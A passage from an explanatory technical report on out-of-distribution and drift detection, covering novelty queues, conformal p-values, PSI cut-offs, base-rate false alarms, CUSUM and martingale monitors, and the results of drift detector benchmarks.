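The method assumes that unfamiliar inputs arrive often enough to fill the queue, and that later ones resemble earlier ones. If only 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a queue of 2,048 must hold at least 1,948 familiar inputs or original crops. Familiar inputs that resemble those in the queue then get higher scores and may cause false alarms. Yang and colleagues saw detection decline for this reason when the queue was very large.

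An early mistake does not directly cause more mistakes, because the system uses only the familiar store to decide what enters the queue. But a very odd familiar input can stay in the queue indefinitely, since only inputs that look even less familiar can push it out. Old entries also take up room when the kind of unfamiliar input changes. In a test with CIFAR-100 as the familiar source, the miss rate for textures was 35% when they arrived first, 45% when they arrived after scenes and house numbers, and 54% without the queue.

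A second store can also make detection much worse. Abbas and colleagues tried one containing patches from about 28 defective products, and the AUROC fell by 0.23 for pills and 0.30 for screws. Most of a defective screw looks like a good screw, so many of the stored "defect" patches probably showed no defect. A photograph of a house number has much less in common with the familiar images, so it is safer to store.

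### The privacy cost of keeping raw data

None of these detectors needs the original images once it has the embeddings. But if engineers replace the network, they need the originals to rebuild the store, because the old embeddings are not comparable with the new ones. The originals may be street scenes with faces and number plates, or patients' scans, and keeping them for years increases the harm a leak could do.

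Storing only embeddings reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Face recognition works by comparing embeddings, so an embedding can still identify a person. Summaries of whole classes reveal less about any one case. incDFM's novelty detector relies mainly on such summaries, although it also keeps a small set of past inputs to decide when to stop selecting. Rios and colleagues chose this design to save memory and prevent forgetting, not for privacy. But if engineers store only summaries, they have to collect new cases when they change the network.

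## How is the alarm threshold set?

Unfamiliarity scores have no natural scale. A distance of 0.6 may be ordinary for one network's embeddings and extreme for another's, so engineers usually base the threshold on the scores of familiar cases. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* (2024) gives the standard rule, which is to score a set of familiar inputs and set the threshold so that a chosen share of them, typically 5%, score above it. With 1,000 familiar inputs and a 5% share, the threshold is the 950th score in ascending order.

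### Scoring each case with itself left out

Suppose the stored cases are the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the score is the distance to the nearest stored case. If an engineer scores these five cases against the full store, every score is 0, because each case matches itself. A threshold set from those scores will also be 0, and any new input that isn't an exact copy of a stored case will raise an alarm. If the engineer instead scores each case against the other four, the scores are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 7, which show how far apart familiar cases lie.

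For nearest-neighbour search, leaving a case out just means ignoring its match with itself. A score that has to be fitted to the data, such as one based on a trained model, needs a new fit for each case. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) warns that this takes a lot of computation on large collections. The leave-one-out method also works only if the detector fitted to all the cases gives nearly the same scores as the detectors fitted with one case missing. With video, removing one frame leaves an almost identical frame in the store, so engineers should remove the whole drive it came from.

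A calibration set avoids these problems, since its cases never enter the store. The price is a smaller store.

The percentile rule fixes the false alarm rate but not the miss rate. Suppose familiar scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that 5% of them exceed 1.645. With this threshold, the detector misses 1% of unfamiliar inputs if their scores have the same spread around 4, and 74% if they have the same spread around 1. We can't tell from the familiar data which kind will turn up. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) likewise notes that familiar data are enough to choose a false alarm rate, but that weighing false alarms against misses takes unfamiliar data. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) reports that detectors with the usual 5% threshold missed between 32% and 91% of unfamiliar inputs on the OpenOOD benchmark when CIFAR-10 was the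 familiar source.

### Conformal p-values

With few calibration cases, the percentile rule raises more false alarms than intended. For example, the 95th percentile of 20 scores is the second highest. A new familiar input is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined ranking, so it lands above that threshold with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, instead of the intended 5%.

Conformal p-values correct this by counting the new input as one of the cases. If the n calibration scores are s_1, …, s_n and the new score is s, then

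$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}$$

where # means "the number of". With 99 calibration cases, two of which score higher than the new input, p = (1 + 2)/100 = 0.03. To aim for 5% false alarms, the system raises an alarm whenever p is at most 0.05.

The ranking argument shows why this works. Leaving ties aside, p is at most α only if the new score is among the highest ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ of the n + 1 scores, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For a familiar input this has probability

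$$\frac{\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

With 20 calibration cases and α = 0.05, an input has to outscore all 20 to raise an alarm, which a familiar input does 1 time in 21, or 4.8%. This false alarm rate doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed or how good the detector is. A detector that assigned scores at random would have the same rate, but would miss 95% of unfamiliar inputs.

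Because of the added 1, p can never fall below 1/(n + 1). With 99 calibration cases the minimum is 0.01, whether the new input is slightly stranger than all of them or completely unlike anything in the store. A system that required p to be at most 0.001 would need at least 999 calibration cases to ever raise an alarm. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, notes that the guarantee also relies on keeping the calibration cases separate from the ones used to build the detector.

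### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that if the new input is familiar, every ordering of it and the calibration cases must be equally likely. Calibration frames from summer and new frames from winter break this condition, even if the engineer would call both familiar. Unnoticed faults in the calibration set also break it, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection for Functional Data with Elastic Distance Metrics* (2025) points out. Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration cases are defective products that score higher than every good one. The 5% threshold then falls in the middle of the defects' scores, and about half of all similar defects raise no alarm.

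The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that an engineer might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain that someone with one "unlucky" set can get too many false alarms for as long as they use it. If the scores have no ties and the cases are independent, the long-run false alarm rate for a given calibration set follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. Its two parameters are ℓ = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ and n + 1 − ℓ. For a 5% target this gives:

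| Calibration cases | Distribution of the false alarm rate | Range for 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Beta(5, 96) | 1.6% to 9.9% |
| 1,000 | Beta(50, 951) | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | Beta(500, 9501) | 4.6% to 5.4% |

An engineer who wants more certainty that the false alarm rate stays within 5% can raise the threshold. With 1,000 calibration cases, the usual threshold is the 50th-highest score. Using the 41st-highest instead keeps the rate within 5% for at least nine calibration sets in ten. Bates and colleagues derive a more general adjustment that holds for every threshold at once. With 1,000 cases and the same nine-in-ten assurance, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038, so the detector catches somewhat fewer unfamiliar inputs.

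Sharing one calibration set causes more trouble when engineers combine p-values to test a whole batch. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine them, adds up −2 ln p over the inputs and raises an alarm if the total is too high. It assumes that the p-values are independent, but conformal p-values are dependent because a calibration set whose scores happen to be low makes all of them too small. Bates and colleagues show that if the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is above 70%. They also derive a corrected version of the test.

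Finally, the guaranteed false alarm rate is an average over all kinds of familiar input. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) found that a single threshold can give very different false alarm rates for different classes. Suppose the rate is 2% for daylight frames and 8% for night frames. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate is the intended 5%. If 90% of the frames are taken at night, it rises to 7.4%, even though none of the frames are of a new kind.

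One remedy is to calibrate each class separately. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026), which describes a detector for unusual astronomical objects, compares each new spectrum only with calibration spectra of its predicted class. Each comparison then uses fewer cases, so the smallest possible p-value is larger. The false alarm rate is still an average within each class. With the threshold at 5%, the rate among familiar spectra with high anomaly scores was closer to 25%.

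*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) explains that the p-values of fresh familiar inputs should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If far more than a tenth of them fall below 0.1, something is wrong with the calibration.

### Fixed cut-offs for the population stability index

Banks often compare the population stability index (PSI) with two fixed numbers instead of calibrating a threshold. They take no action below 0.1, investigate between 0.1 and 0.25, and consider rebuilding the credit scorecard at 0.25 or above. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the name PSI and these cut-offs to a 1994 book by Edward Lewis on credit scoring. Lewis did not derive the cut-offs from a false alarm rate or a particular size of change.

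Their meaning depends heavily on batch size. When reference data is plentiful, the earlier formula for the average PSI when nothing has changed simplifies to (bins − 1)/(batch size). The first two columns of figures below are calculated from this formula and the chi-squared distribution, using ten bins. The last two come from simulations by Potgieter and colleagues, in which the changed population had a true PSI of 0.1.

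| Customers in batch | Average PSI, no change | Exceeded by 5% of unchanged batches | Unchanged batches reaching 0.25 | Changed batches reaching 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.045 | 0.085 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

With 50 customers, the average PSI is high enough to prompt an investigation even when the population hasn't changed, and nearly a quarter of unchanged batches score high enough to prompt a new scorecard. A change with a true PSI of 0.1 is well below the 0.25 threshold for a new scorecard, so it is partly by design that it almost never reaches that threshold with 500 customers. With 50, however, the same change reaches it more than half the time.

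A bank can find a suitable cut-off by simulation, as du Pisanie and colleagues describe. It draws a random batch of the right size using the old share of customers in each bin, computes the batch's PSI, and repeats this many times. The cut-off is the value that 5% of the results exceed. The simulation requires only the old shares and the batch size, so the bank can run it before any new customers arrive.

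This fixes the false alarm rate, but a very large portfolio will trigger alarms for trivial changes. Potgieter and colleagues propose testing whether any bin's share has moved by more than a tolerated amount. But their recommended tolerance is a multiple of the sampling error, so it shrinks as the portfolio grows. In their examples, it is about 4 percentage points per bin for 50 customers in five bins, and 0.15 points for 10,000 customers in 20 bins. A bank that wants to ignore small changes in a large portfolio would have to base the tolerance on the business consequences of those changes instead.

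In *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, Burakov and Sudjianto (2026) suggest putting a 95% confidence band around each PSI value. In a public collection of loan applications, PSI jumped in April 2020, when lockdowns cut the sample to as few as 82 applications in a week. The band was very wide, and they attribute the jump to the small sample. From May onwards, PSI was lower but still elevated, and the band was narrow, which they interpret as a real change.

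The bands are useful for spotting weeks with few customers, but the advice to act when a band excludes zero gives too many false alarms, because PSI is nearly always above zero by chance. For an unchanged batch of 200 customers in ten bins with an average PSI, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.015, so the band runs from 0.016 to 0.074 and excludes zero. The right comparison is with the PSI values that unchanged batches produce, as in the table.

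### Thresholds tuned on known outliers

An engineer with examples of unfamiliar inputs can choose the threshold that best separates them from familiar ones. In the earlier example, scores centre on 0 for familiar inputs and on 4 for one kind of unfamiliar input. With equal numbers of each, a threshold of 2 makes the fewest errors, flagging 2% of the familiar inputs and missing 2% of the unfamiliar ones. But it misses 84% of the other kind of unfamiliar input, whose scores centre on 1.

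Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, measured this problem with a procedure called OD-test, which uses three collections of images:

1. Build the detector on a familiar collection.
2. Tune its threshold, and any other settings, to separate held-out familiar images from a collection of known outliers.
3. Test it on fresh familiar images and a different collection of outliers.

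Each method was tested on 308 combinations of image collections, with familiar and unfamiliar images weighted equally, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A network trained directly to tell familiar images from the known outliers was nearly perfect on those two collections, but its accuracy fell to 68% on the third. The best method averaged less than 80%. Methods with more adjustable settings generally lost the most accuracy, because they had more ways to fit the peculiarities of the known outliers. A single threshold is less flexible, but it can still be set too high or too low.

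These detectors are old, and current embeddings separate images much better. But the experiment is still a good reason to test a tuned threshold on kinds of outliers that were not used to tune it.

*Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) tunes the threshold without outliers, using familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong as stand-ins. In every test, the resulting threshold was stricter than the best one for the real outliers, so it flagged more inputs than necessary.

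Tuning on examples makes more sense when engineers know what they must catch. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) controls the miss rate of a camera-based fire alarm. The ranking argument for conformal p-values also applies, with the roles reversed. If a system has scores for 99 pictures of fires and raises an alarm at or above the fifth-lowest score, it misses a new fire with probability 5/100. This holds only for fires that resemble the ones in the pictures.

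### Learning the threshold from an expert's labels

A deployed system can collect its own examples of unfamiliar inputs if a person checks its alarms. The inspectors described earlier corrected the store. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, leave the detector alone and use an expert's labels to move the threshold:

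1. Start with the threshold so low that every input raises an alarm. An expert labels each one as familiar or unfamiliar.
2. For each possible threshold, estimate the share of unfamiliar inputs that it would miss, and add a safety margin for the uncertainty in that estimate. The margin shrinks as labels accumulate.
3. Switch to the highest threshold for which the estimate plus the margin is within the target, such as 5%.
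4. Keep sending the expert all the alarms, plus a random sample of the inputs that raised none. Update the estimates and repeat.

The expert has to check a random sample of the accepted inputs because an unfamiliar input that was wrongly accepted raises no alarm. If the sample is a fifth of the accepted inputs, each unfamiliar one the expert finds counts as five in the estimate, since there are probably about four more among the inputs that weren't checked.

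Yamada and colleagues extend the method by also retraining the score. Once the expert has identified enough unfamiliar inputs, a small neural network learns to distinguish their embeddings from those of familiar inputs. In tests with CIFAR-10 as the familiar source and a fixed mix of unfamiliar images, both methods kept misses below 5%. When both started from the same confidence-based score, retraining raised the share of familiar images accepted without review by over 40%.

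The drawback is that the expert has to label every input until the safety margin falls below the target miss rate. With 100 candidate thresholds and a 10% chance of failure, the margin that Yamada and colleagues use in their proof falls to 5% only after about 25,000 unfamiliar inputs. In their experiments they used a smaller margin, with tuned constants, which falls to 5% after about 700. The experiments show that the method can work, but the proof doesn't cover the version they tested. A fifth of the inputs in those experiments were unfamiliar. If only one in a thousand were, the expert would have to label about 700,000 inputs to find 700 unfamiliar ones.

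Both methods also assume that the expert is always right and that the kinds of unfamiliar input stay the same. When Yamada and colleagues switched from easy unfamiliar images to harder ones, the miss rate rose above 5% and stayed there until the system had collected new labels. In one such test, the retrained score did worse at first than the fixed one because it had been tuned to the earlier images. Discarding old labels sooner speeds up recovery but leaves fewer labels, which makes the margin larger.

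### Weighing false alarms against misses

A 5% limit on either error is only a convention. Yamada and colleagues note that a false alarm about cancer may lead to another test, while a missed cancer can be fatal. Shafaei and colleagues mention that engineers could consider such risks, and how often outliers occur, when choosing the threshold, but leave the details to the engineers.

The calculation is short. Let π be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, c_F the cost of a false alarm and c_M the cost of a miss. At threshold t, let F(t) be the false alarm rate and M(t) the miss rate. The average cost per input is

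$$C(t)=(1-\pi)\,c_F\,F(t)+\pi\,c_M\,M(t)$$

Raising the threshold slightly removes false alarms on familiar inputs that score close to t, and adds misses of unfamiliar inputs that score close to t. At the best threshold the two effects cancel. If f and g are the probability densities of familiar and unfamiliar scores, this happens when

$$\frac{g(t)}{f(t)}=\frac{(1-\pi)\,c_F}{\pi\,c_M}$$

provided that the ratio on the left rises with the score. In other words, the system should raise an alarm when the expected cost of ignoring the input exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm.

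Suppose familiar scores centre on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. The ratio g(t)/f(t) is then exp(3t − 4.5), so the best threshold is

$$t=1.5+\frac13\ln\frac{1-\pi}{100\,\pi}$$

The table gives costs per 1,000 inputs, in units of one false alarm.

| Unfamiliar inputs | Best threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Cost at best threshold | Cost at 5% false alarms | Cost with no detector |
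|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.6% | 133 | 137 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2% | 23% | 35 | 59 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.0 | 0.1% | 51% | 6 | 51 | 10 |

The usual threshold, which flags 5% of familiar inputs, is close to the best when one input in 100 is unfamiliar. When only one in 10,000 is unfamiliar, the same threshold leads to five times as much loss from errors as having no detector at all, because nearly every alarm is false. The best threshold in that case misses half the unfamiliar inputs.

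In practice engineers rarely know g, the distribution of unfamiliar scores, for the same reason that they can't control misses in advance. But they can limit the false alarm rate without it. A detector that caught every unfamiliar input would save πc_M per input on average, and its false alarms would cost (1 − π)c_F F. It is worth running only if

$$F<\frac{\pi\,c_M}{(1-\pi)\,c_F}$$

With one unfamiliar input in 10,000 and the same costs, the limit on the false alarm rate is 1%. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate would cost more than it saved even if it caught every unfamiliar input.

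## Why do monitors that run continuously raise so many false alarms?

Suppose a system receives a million inputs a day, of which 1,000 are unfamiliar. A detector that catches 90% of the unfamiliar inputs with a 5% false alarm rate raises 900 true alarms. It also raises 49,950 false ones, which is 5% of the other 999,000 inputs, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. At one minute per alarm, a person would need about 850 hours to check a day's alarms.

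Let π be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, D the share of those that the detector catches, and F the false alarm rate. Half the alarms are real when πD = (1 − π)F, so

$$F=\frac{\pi D}{1-\pi}=\frac{0.001\times 0.9}{0.999}\approx 0.09\%$$

The false alarm rate would have to fall to about a fifty-fifth of its original level. Raising the threshold that far would also make the detector miss more unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves with the same spread, and a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate detects 90% of unfamiliar inputs. The table shows what happens each day as the threshold rises.

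| False alarm rate | Unfamiliar inputs caught | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 73% | 726 | 9,990 | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 435 | 999 | 30% |
| 0.031% | 31% | 310 | 310 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 21% | 214 | 100 | 68% |

With this detector, half the alarms are real only if it misses more than two-thirds of the unfamiliar inputs.

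Axelsson made this argument about software that detects intrusions into computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base rate is the share of cases that are real, and people tend to ignore it when they interpret an alarm. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers log 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Even a detector that caught both would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be real. Catching more intrusions hardly helps, because the false alarms come from the harmless events, which are far more numerous.

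Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device long before half its alarms were false. Axelsson also cites old security advice that an attacker should try to bypass a building's alarm during working hours, because staff who are used to false alarms are likely to be lax if it goes off.

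### Many tests, every day

A monitor that compares batches has a similar problem even if nothing changes. If it tests 100 features (such as a customer's age or income) every day, each with a 5% false alarm rate, it raises an average of five false alarms a day. If the tests are independent, only 0.6% of days (0.95¹⁰⁰) have no false alarms. Alarms on related features tend to occur together, which makes days with no alarms and days with many more common, but the average is still five.

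The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the tests, limits the chance of any false alarm to 5% whether or not the tests are independent. But it also makes each test more likely to miss a real change. The table shows how often a test would detect a change that moves a feature's average by three standard errors.

| Tests that share the 5% | False alarm rate of each test | Changes detected |
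|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 85% |
| 100 features on one day | 0.05% | 32% |
| 100 features every day for a year | 0.00014% | 3% |

With batches four times as large, the same change would equal six standard errors instead of three, and the last two detection rates would rise to 99% and 88%. But each batch would take four times as long to collect.

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a study from a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, measured the false alarms of five detectors under continuous monitoring: the population stability index (PSI), the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, maximum mean discrepancy, a classifier that tells old cases from new, and least-squares density difference, which directly estimates the difference between the old and new probability densities. PSI raised frequent false alarms on small batches but became much more stable above about 200 cases. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov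 test and the two other statistical tests fluctuated at every batch size, though they were more reliable than PSI when data was scarce. Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms but often also reduced the number of real changes detected.

With a fixed PSI cut-off, larger batches would produce fewer false alarms, because PSI shrinks as the batch grows when the data's distribution hasn't changed. But a test calibrated to 5% should raise false alarms about 5% of the time at any batch size.

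### Cumulative sums

Engineers may also keep adding new cases to one growing batch and repeat the test each time. With a standard 5% test, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten equally spaced tests and 37% after 100. If they keep testing forever, a false alarm is certain. Continuous monitoring needs tests that account for this repetition.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, is one of the oldest. Let s_t be the unfamiliarity score of input t, measured in standard deviations above the familiar average. The monitor updates a running total:

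$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+s_t-k)$$

A CUSUM chart raises an alarm when its running total, C_t, exceeds a limit h. Each new score is added to the total after subtracting an allowance k, often 0.5, which pulls the total back towards zero while nothing has changed. Suppose k is 0.5 and four scores in a row are 1.2, 0.9, 1.4 and 0.8. None exceeds 1.645, the 5% threshold for a single score, but the total climbs from zero to 0.7, 1.1, 2.0 and 2.3. A small, lasting change can therefore set off an alarm even when no single score would.

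The usual guarantee is an average time between false alarms. If familiar scores are independent and follow a bell curve, k = 0.5 and h = 5 give one false alarm about every 930 inputs, or about 1,000 a day for a monitor that receives a million inputs a day. The monitor detects a rise of one standard deviation after about ten inputs. Raising h to 12 reduces false alarms to about one a day, and detection still takes only about 24 inputs, because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with h while the delay grows only in proportion to it. Detecting a rise of less than k can take almost as long as the average time between false alarms, because the total keeps falling back.

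### Betting against "nothing has changed"

A conformal test martingale offers a stronger guarantee, a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the inputs have changed:

1. Compute a conformal p-value for each new score by ranking it among all earlier scores, breaking ties at random. Then add the score to the comparison set.
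2. Multiply the gambler's wealth by εp^(ε−1), where ε is a number between 0 and 1. Low p-values increase the wealth and high ones reduce it.
3. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

With ε = 0.5, the multiplier is 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 1 halves it. If the wealth starts at one unit, two p-values of 0.01 in a row raise it to 25, which triggers an alarm.

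If the scores are exchangeable, so that every ordering of them is equally likely, the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The average multiplier is then 1, which makes the game fair. A gambler who starts with 1 unit and stops on reaching 20 can't have an average wealth above 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. This bound, known as Ville's inequality and published in 1939, holds no matter how often the engineer looks or how long the monitor runs.

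The drawback is that the gambler loses money while nothing changes. With ε = 0.5, wealth typically shrinks by about a fifth per input, and after a long quiet period it takes many low p-values to recover. E-detectors avoid this by starting a new bet at every step, but like CUSUM, they control only the average time between false alarms. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) changes a different part of the method, giving past cases different weights so that the monitor can allow for a change in the mix of inputs.

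### Why the guarantee failed on real forecasts

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a martingale monitor on three pretrained forecasting models. A small filter corrected each model's forecasts by learning from the latest errors. The monitor tracked those errors and triggered a protective response when they seemed to change. They ran three versions of the system on five public data streams, including weather, electricity use and road traffic. With α = 0.05, all 135 runs raised at least one alarm, and some raised more than 1,000. If the guarantee had applied, they would have expected alarms in no more than about seven runs.

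Some of these alarms may have been correct, because real weather and traffic do change. But two control experiments show that real changes don't explain all of them. When Han and Qu gave the same monitor random, exchangeable scores, at most one run in 60 raised an alarm. When they ran the whole system on artificial streams with no change in them, each of the 60 runs raised between 33 and 42 alarms.

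The exchangeability assumption failed. A follow-up paper, *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced the alarms on the artificial streams to the filter, which was still learning how noisy the data was. Its scores rose gradually as it learned, and the monitor registered the trend as a change. Fixing the noise estimate stopped nearly all of these alarms but made no difference on the real streams.

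A second cause was overlap between consecutive forecasts. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, 95 of them shared with the next forecast, and its score combined the errors on all 96. One bad step could therefore raise 96 scores in a row, and the martingale counted each as new evidence. Exchangeable scores would not cluster like this. Han and colleagues isolated the effect with artificial data and a scorer that already had the correct settings. Two or three runs in 60 raised an alarm when every forecast had fresh data, compared with 58 or 59 when consecutive forecasts shared data. Using only every 96th score restored the guarantee.

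Overlap doesn't account for all the alarms on real data either. Han and colleagues removed the overlap by scoring each of the 96 forecast steps separately, and between 21 and 90 of 90 runs still raised an alarm, depending on the step. Without the filter, the original models' errors also set off the monitor in all 45 runs. Forecast errors tend to persist, because whatever makes a forecast too low one hour is often still there the next. The same is probably true of camera frames from one drive.

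Changing the test did not help. Han and Qu replayed the p-values through e-detectors, which raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold they tried. Passing only every 96th score to the martingale worked better, reducing the number of full-system runs with an alarm from 45 of 45 to 11 in the follow-up.

On the weather stream, the alarms also did damage because each one reset part of the filter. With two of the three models, the corrected forecasts went so badly wrong that all six runs had to stop. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) describes a milder version of this problem, in which frequent false alarms lead to excessive retraining and can lower a model's accuracy.

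The filter could also hide a real change from the monitor. Han and colleagues added a lasting change to the data and applied an e-detector to the errors of the original models. The detector raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the matching runs without the change. It raised no alarms when applied to the errors of the corrected forecasts, because the filter had already adjusted to the change. A store that adds every accepted reading from a worn bearing hides the wear in the same way.

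### Tracking errors instead of novelty

Many changes in the inputs do no harm, and a monitor that ignores them raises fewer needless alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas, in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), watch the model's error rate instead. They compute an upper limit U on the error rate in the original data, and a lower limit L on the average error rate since deployment. The system raises an alarm when

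$$L>U+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{tol}}$$

where ε_tol is the increase that engineers are willing to tolerate. L comes from a confidence sequence, a series of limits that has a high probability of being correct at every moment at once. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore limited, as with a martingale.

If U is 11% and the tolerance is 2 points, the alarm sounds when L passes 13%. Averaging can delay the alarm. Suppose the model has an error rate of 10% on its first 10,000 inputs and 20% from then on. Even without any allowance for sampling error, the average takes almost 4,300 more inputs to reach 13%. Larger increases are detected sooner, and *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows the same pattern in the expected delay of another test of this kind.

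The method needs the correct answer for every input straight away, which a bank predicting defaults doesn't have. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, use a second model to estimate the first one's errors. Its estimates can be poor as long as they mostly rank large errors above small ones:

1. On past cases with known answers, choose a cut-off for what counts as a large error, and a cut-off on the estimated error above which the system flags an input. Choose them so that most flagged inputs really have large errors.
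2. Record how many past cases the system flags wrongly.
3. In use, track the share of inputs that it flags, and subtract the share that it flagged wrongly in the past. What remains is an estimate of the minimum share with large errors.
4. Raise an alarm when this share, with an allowance for sampling error, exceeds the original share by more than the tolerance.

Suppose 10% of past cases had large errors, and the system correctly flagged 8% of all cases and wrongly flagged another 2%. If it now flags 17% of inputs, at least 15% probably have large errors. That is 5 points above the past rate, which is enough for an alarm if the tolerance is 3 points and the sample is large.

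Amoukou and colleagues tested the cut-offs on four datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals. The second model explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors. Even so, usually no more than a quarter of the flags were false alarms after the data changed, and the system flagged 40% to 90% of the large errors.

The limit on false alarms holds only if wrongly flagged inputs do not become more common. The second model also learned from past cases, so it may overestimate the first model's errors on new inputs that the first model handles well. In Amoukou and colleagues' setup, both methods also assume that the inputs are independent, so persistent errors like those in the forecasts could be a problem here too.

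### Late alarms and false ones

*Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) compared drift detectors that track a model's error rate with those that compare the distribution of new inputs with the old. It tested both kinds on three artificial data streams and two real ones.

ADWIN, which looks for a shift in the average error, was the best detector when the artificial data changed suddenly. It caught every change in the first changed batch, with no false alarms. Detectors that compared inputs did worse. On one stream of simulated loan applications, one based on KL divergence flagged 32% of unchanged batches, and most of the others missed the change in some or all of the trials. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest this happened because they had converted the data's categories into rows made up mostly of zeros.

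ADWIN did less well in harder conditions. When one class was twice as common as the other, it raised no false alarms but detected the change only after about 80% of the test batches had passed. HDDM-W, another error-based detector, reacted at once but flagged every unchanged batch. When the change took 10,000 inputs or more, the false alarm rates of the error-based detectors rose as high as 100%. Some of those alarms may have been early rather than false, because the software that generated the data normally centres a gradual change on the chosen point, so a slow change begins well before it.

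On the real streams, ADWIN flagged the week in 1997 when a change in Australian electricity trading took effect, and it raised no false alarms. Most of the other combinations of detector and settings flagged that week and every week before it. In the airline data, flight delays follow a different pattern from Friday to Sunday. The best result was an alarm on Friday and a false alarm on one of the two days before it, while most detectors flagged both of those days. These false alarm rates are very rough because they are based on only two days. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues concluded that the detectors were "not fully reliable" as alarm systems.

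False alarm rates also depend on which model the detector monitors. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) ran three detectors on the errors that three classifiers made on one artificial stream with gradual changes. The classifiers were naive Bayes, a simple probability model; a Hoeffding tree, which grows a decision tree as data arrives; and an adaptive version of that tree, which also replaces outdated branches. The table gives the average number of inputs between false alarms. DDM raises an alarm when the error rate climbs well above its lowest past level.

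| Detector | Naive Bayes | Hoeffding tree | Adaptive tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 9,728 | 6,846 | 4,365 |
| CUSUM | 91,195 | 70,801 | 28,891 |
| DDM | 238,456 | 1,408 | 23,130 |

DDM raised false alarms about 170 times as often with the Hoeffding tree as with naive Bayes. The detectors that raised fewer false alarms also missed many changes. With naive Bayes, CUSUM missed 60% of the changes and DDM 70%, compared with 40% for ADWIN.

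Reported false alarm rates differ partly because researchers count alarms differently. A detector may raise several alarms about one change, and some benchmarks count all but the first as false. Iovine and colleagues call the later ones repeated alarms and leave them out of the false alarm rate. An engineer still has to deal with them, although grouping alarms that arrive close together would help.

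*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 detectors on real data with inserted changes. SEED and STEPD, which both watch the error rate, were the most accurate overall. ABCD was somewhat less accurate but raised the fewest false alarms among the accurate detectors. Cerqueira and colleagues first shuffled the data to remove any changes already in it. This also removed the persistence that set off the forecast monitors, so false alarms could be more common on unshuffled streams.

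### What practitioners report

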